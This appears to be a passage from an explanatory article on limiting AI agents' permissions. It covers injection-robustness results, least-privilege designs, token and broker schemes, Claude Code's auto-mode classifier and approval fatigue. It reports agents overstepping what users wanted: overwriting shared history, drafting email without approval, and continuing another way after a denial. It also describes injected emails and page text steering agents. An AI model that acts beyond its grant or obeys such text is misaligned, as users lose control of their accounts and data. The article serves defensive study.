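The desktop and browser tests come closest to an agent working in a person's logged-in accounts. But they are different tests, so the fall from 57.1% to zero doesn't measure how much the models improved. The Gray Swan results are a fairer comparison because both models took the same test. The success rate there fell by almost two thirds in about two months. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of this kind. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

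Repeated attempts help attackers, though less than the success rate for a single attempt might suggest. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded by the 20th attempt. The measured rate was 78.6% even after 200 attempts, so in some test cases every attempt probably failed. Attackers may gain more by finding one text that works and sending it to many people whose agents use the same model.

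Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true rate of about 2%. Real attackers also adapt to a model's defences after its release. Developers try to anticipate this, as OpenAI did when it trained an AI system to search for injections that work against its Atlas browser. But in December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

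These percentages don't measure how much harm a successful attack would do, which depends mostly on the agent's credentials. An attacker who fools an agent that can only read a delivery calendar learns some delivery dates, but one who fools an agent logged in to the administrator's email may be able to request password resets for her other accounts and read the replies.

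## Can an agent's permission be limited to the task it was given?

An agent's permission can be partly limited to its task. Software can reliably restrict an agent to one shop, one sum of money and ten minutes, but it is much worse at determining whether an order within those limits is the one the user wanted. Products have mostly relied on confirmation prompts for that judgement, and users of one popular coding agent approve 97% of them.

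### Four limits on one purchase

An agent's permission for a task should be the overlap of four sets of actions: what the user may do (U), what she has granted for this task (G), what her employer's policy allows (P), and what the owner of the website or other resource allows (R). In symbols, the permission is

A = U ∩ G ∩ P ∩ R

where ∩ keeps only the actions that both sides contain. An action outside any one of the four sets is outside A, even if the other three allow it.

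Suppose the office administrator asks her agent to restock the office kitchen.

- **U:** Her account with an office supplier can order anything in the catalogue, up to $1,000 an order.
- **G:** She lets the agent buy kitchen equipment today for up to $200 in total.
- **P:** Her employer bans gift cards and requires a manager's approval for any item over $100.
- **R:** The supplier accepts agents' orders for goods in stock, but agents may not pay in instalments.

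The agent may therefore buy kitchen equipment that is in stock today, paying in full and spending up to $100 per item and $200 in total. It delegates the search for a kettle to a second agent, with a narrower permission to buy one item for under $40 within ten minutes.

| What the second agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A $35 kettle after four minutes | Goes through | It is inside every limit |
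| A $45 kettle | Fails | The second agent's limit is $40, although the first agent could have bought it |
| A $35 kettle after twelve minutes | Fails | The permission has expired |
| A $30 gift card | Fails | It is not kitchen equipment, and the employer bans gift cards |
| Another $35 kettle after five minutes | Fails only if the system has a record of the first | Each order on its own is inside the limits |

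Splitting a permission creates the same problem as repeating an order. If the first agent gave six others permission to spend just under $40 each, together they could spend almost $240. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of the shared limit before each purchase, as Blackburn and colleagues proposed for payments. The system would set aside $40 for the kettle and return $5 to the limit if the kettle cost $35.

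If the supplier's reply never arrives, the $40 should stay reserved until someone finds out whether the order went through. Withdrawing the agent's permission would prevent another attempt but would not reveal what happened to the first. An ordinary program would retry with the same reference number, so the supplier could discard a duplicate. An agent might instead order a different kettle or use another supplier, and the supplier receiving the new order would not recognise it as a retry.

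Nobody in this example knows all four sets of rules. The supplier doesn't know about the employer's $100 limit, and the employer may not know the supplier's rule on instalments. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes combining the rules on the company's side, with a ceiling on each role's permissions, a classifier that judges what the task needs, and a policy that prohibits certain combinations of permissions. The supplier would still have to enforce its own rules, or state them in a form that the company's software could check.

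A credential can also leave out limits that the user set. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail service can check that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which designers should apply least privilege, from which tools the agent has down to details of a call such as the recipient and amount. If a supplier offers only a "place orders" permission, that permission can't limit the agent to buying one item under $40.

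### Why nobody can write the exact permission in advance

The administrator grants permissions before the agent has a plan. The agent may have to look at several shops before it knows which one to log in to, and different plans for the same job can require different permissions. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that prepares a report from approved records on the user's own machine with one that sends a larger set of data to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission it uses, even though the agent could have written the report without those permissions.

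Agents often choose tools with more power than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 AI models in 544 scenarios, in which six of the models did this more than 30% of the time. One remedy is to let an agent explore with very little access, choose a plan, and only then request any further access the plan requires. The kettle agent, for example, could compare prices without logging in anywhere.

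What an agent reads during a task can steer its actions. The agent may take a kettle's $35 price from a product page, but it should not let the page raise its spending limit to $400. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice within the agent's permission from information that would widen that permission. Prompt injection makes this distinction hard to enforce, and it blurs further when agents summarise. "The manager approved sending this report to Alice" can become "the manager approved sending this report" by the time another agent reads it.

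Permissions can also outlast the task they were given for. If the agent buys the kettle after four minutes, its ten-minute permission stays open for another six. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from whether each action was allowed when the agent took it. Longer gaps between approval and action are more dangerous. A manager might approve a payment on Monday and withdraw the approval on Tuesday, while the payment is queued for Wednesday. A system that checked the approval only on Monday would still send the money.

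### Working out the smallest permission

Zhou and Zhang sort the research on these problems into four families. The first derives a policy from the task, and the second attaches permission to an identified agent and limits what that agent can pass on. The third checks each action before it runs, and the fourth tracks where data may go.

MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) sits between an agent and the services the agent uses, such as a mailbox or calendar, and derives its policy from the agent's plan.

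1. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to carry out.
2. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes permit each operation and works out the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan.
3. If the agent does not have all of these yet, MiniScope asks the user. She can allow the addition once, for this session or always, or refuse it.
4. The agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope.
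5. MiniScope intercepts every call and checks it against the permissions. If the call passes, MiniScope replaces the session token with the user's real credential and forwards the call.

Overlapping scopes complicate the second step. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized through more than one scope. Suppose a task needs operations *a* and *b*. One scope covers *a* and two other operations, another covers *b* and two others, and a third covers *a*, *b* and two others. Picking the narrowest scope for each would give the agent six operations, whereas the third scope alone gives it four. MiniScope assigns each scope a weight based on how many operations it permits, then uses integer linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to find the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the plan.

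Counting operations is only one way to compare permissions. One scope might let an agent read every calendar, while another might let it read and edit only one. Neither scope contains the other, so there may be no unique smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope relies on its cost model to choose between such scopes.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. MiniScope made tasks take 1% to 6% longer. When language models chose the permissions themselves, proprietary models reached 70% to 83% optimality and open-source models reached 20% to 34%, though today's models would probably do better. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

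MiniScope assumes that each service's tools do what their documentation describes and that the user makes sensible decisions when asked for permission. In one example, an agent with read-only access opens an email that says "Delete this email after replying." The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which triggers a request for full access to the user's mailbox. The request surprises her, and she refuses. But if she had already let the agent send mail, and the email had told it to write to a stranger, MiniScope would have let the message through, because a scope for sending mail covers every recipient.

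Conseca, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), can set finer limits by having a language model write rules for each task. The model reads the user's request and context that the developer has marked as trustworthy. It might let the agent email only one team's address, where a general rule would have allowed anyone at the company. The user can approve the rules before work starts. A rule could be "one item under $40", but the model may write the wrong rule, and an attacker who can alter the trusted context can influence the rules. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) reduces that risk for coding agents by fixing the task's maximum authority before the agent reads any project files. Any agent that takes on part of the work gets its authority from within that limit.

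### Tokens that can only shrink

Once someone has chosen a limit, cryptography can stop later agents from loosening it. Macaroons, one of the token formats mentioned earlier, do this with a function called HMAC, which combines a secret with a piece of text to produce a short code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret. The kettle token might develop like this, starting from a key K that only the supplier knows:

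```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "account 4417")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "total at most $200")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "one item under $40")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "expires at 10:10")
```

The first agent receives s1 and the conditions so far. It adds the two new conditions without contacting the supplier, and passes on only s3 and the full list of conditions. When the order arrives, the supplier starts from K and repeats the calculation. If the result matches s3, nobody has removed or changed a condition. The second agent could add another condition, but it would need s1 to remove the $40 limit, and it cannot recover s1 from s3.

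Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS in which a model selects the permission scopes for a task and Macaroons, tokens that carry conditions on their use, keep later agents within those scopes. If the model selects scopes that are too broad, the later agents inherit them. The supplier's software must also be able to check each condition, and it must keep a record of orders to enforce a limit of one item.

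### Brokers that keep the secret

A narrow token still works for anyone who steals it before it expires. A credential broker avoids this by keeping the secret from the agent, as the gateways described earlier do. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, designed a protocol in which a broker performs only the operation the user has approved. For the kettle, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent prepares the order with a reference in place of the secret. The reference identifies the account but gives no access to it.
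2. The broker turns the order into a standard description that includes the account, the item, the amount, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. It adds a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The administrator's phone shows her the description. If she approves, the phone uses a passkey to sign a hash, which is a short code computed from the description and the random number.
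4. The broker computes the hash again from the order it is about to place. If anyone has changed $35 to $350, the two hashes differ and the signature fails.
5. If everything matches, the broker unlocks the secret with a key that arrived with her approval, places the order and gives the agent only the result.

An agent that works through a broker never holds a credential, so it has none to leak. Yu and colleagues cite an audit that found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. A broker would also have kept a usable token out of the file where PocketOS's agent found one.

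A call through the broker took 1.21 milliseconds in tests, 0.76 milliseconds longer than a direct call. This excludes the time a person needs to read and approve the description, and the tests used software in place of a real passkey device. Yu and colleagues prove that the protocol has six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, protection against an attacker who reads the broker's memory during an operation, requires special hardware.

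As with a gateway, the agent can still make a foolish request. The protocol also lets a user approve unlimited repetitions of an action, which Yu and colleagues suggest for low-risk actions such as reading an inbox. If she did the same for purchases, the agent could keep spending without asking her again, though it still couldn't steal her secret.

### Checking each action

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited let developers choose which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorise each use. An agent with an ordering tool can therefore order ten kettles when the user wanted one. Progent, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies rules to each tool call and its details, and requires approval before anyone loosens those rules. Such rules can easily enforce a $40 spending limit, but it is harder to write one that restricts the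 agent to what the user asked for.

In *auto mode* for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an AI classifier decides whether an action is within the agent's task and may go ahead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless steps, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip the classifier. Everything else goes through a quick check that tends to block when in doubt, and the classifier then reasons more carefully about anything flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the files it has read, so neither the agent nor a hostile web page can persuade it to allow an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

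In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Those 52 cases are the most relevant to task limits, but there are so few that the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. By August, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on a set of simulated attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%.

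In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a programmer might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do so. The classifier would treat the original request as permission for the overwrite. Auto mode therefore depends on how well a few typed sentences convey what the user has consented to, and better detection of dangerous commands would not solve this problem.

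### Following the data

An agent can also cause harm by combining steps that its permissions allow separately. The administrator's agent may need to read her employer's contract prices and message the supplier. If it puts the prices in the message, it stays within both permissions but reveals the company's negotiating position.

Information-flow control tracks data after an agent has read it. CaMeL, as Zhou and Zhang describe it, separates the part of the system that plans from the part that processes outside data. An interpreter records which values each result depends on and checks the rules whenever the agent calls a tool. In the kettle order, a rule could let the price come from the product page but require the delivery address to come from the administrator's account. If hidden text on the page supplied a different address, the interpreter would block the order because the address came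 from the page, without needing to recognise the text as an attack.

Zhou and Zhang report that LLMbda, a mathematical model of agents and their conversations, has machine-checked proofs of limits on how protected data can affect what outsiders observe. The proofs hold within the model, so a real system must still label its data correctly and have sound rules about when data may leave. For example, if a workflow needs only a "yes" to send a draft outside the company, accepting that answer from the wrong source can release the whole document.

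Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that separating planning from data also makes agents less flexible. If an agent learns from a web page that the kettle is out of stock, it may need to change its plan in a way the rules do not cover.

### What a click covers

When software cannot decide whether to allow an action, it usually asks the user. What users approve depends partly on what the prompt shows them, and most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyses, and automatic approval turned on by users was a factor in 80.

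A click can also cover more than the user realises. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a setting called "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. After giving Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way within the app to withdraw that access during the same session. ChatGPT's ordinary chat, by contrast, asked about every action covered by a permission, and they could not approve any in advance. These products change quickly, but research prototypes were often no better. Of the 21 they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

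Denying a request may not stop the agent either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had denied several requests, but the agent carried on another way. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. If a refusal blocks only one command, the agent can still reach the same result with a different one, unless the system also records which result the user rejected.

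### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer might approve nearly all of them too. But *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found, in a small study of a permission system called ConLeash, that only 3 of 16 participants normally read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

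Anthropic tested attention more directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts. They worked in a test environment on projects that were not their own, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own data is at risk. Anthropic also had a product change to justify. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people stop paying attention.

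The comparison makes auto mode look somewhat better than it is, because clearly dangerous commands are the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. The 52 cases in the March test were closer to the harder problem, where an action is reasonable in itself but goes beyond what the user asked for.

Since 14 August, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but many users will no longer see a prompt for other actions. When the classifier allows an action, it is predicting that the user would agree, and she may never learn that there was a decision to make.

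### When a click is informed approval

A click is informed approval if the person can tell from the screen what will happen, and the system then does only that. To approve the kettle order, the administrator would need to see the supplier, the item, the quantity, the total and the deadline. Her click should authorize that order only once. If the price rises or the agent picks a different kettle, the approval should lapse.

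Yu and colleagues state three technical conditions for this. The description must include every detail that affects what the credential will do, a device the user trusts must display it in full, and the broker must carry out exactly what it describes. A message written by the agent does not meet these conditions, because an agent influenced by an attacker could describe a $400 order as a $40 one. The signed payment mandates discussed earlier follow a similar principle.

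None of this makes the user read the approval screen. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about style or strategy rather than safety, but people clearly engage more with a plan than with a stream of single commands. Participants in the ConLeash study also granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the prompt offered them in a convenient form. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and interrupting the user mainly when the agent needs more permission than she has granted.

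The administrator could therefore approve the kitchen order once, with its $200 limit and deadline, and be asked again only if a purchase would exceed the limit or miss the deadline. She would be giving informed approval to a range of purchases without approving the particular kettle. "Always allow orders from this supplier" covers a much wider range, and her approval would be informed only if she understood how wide.
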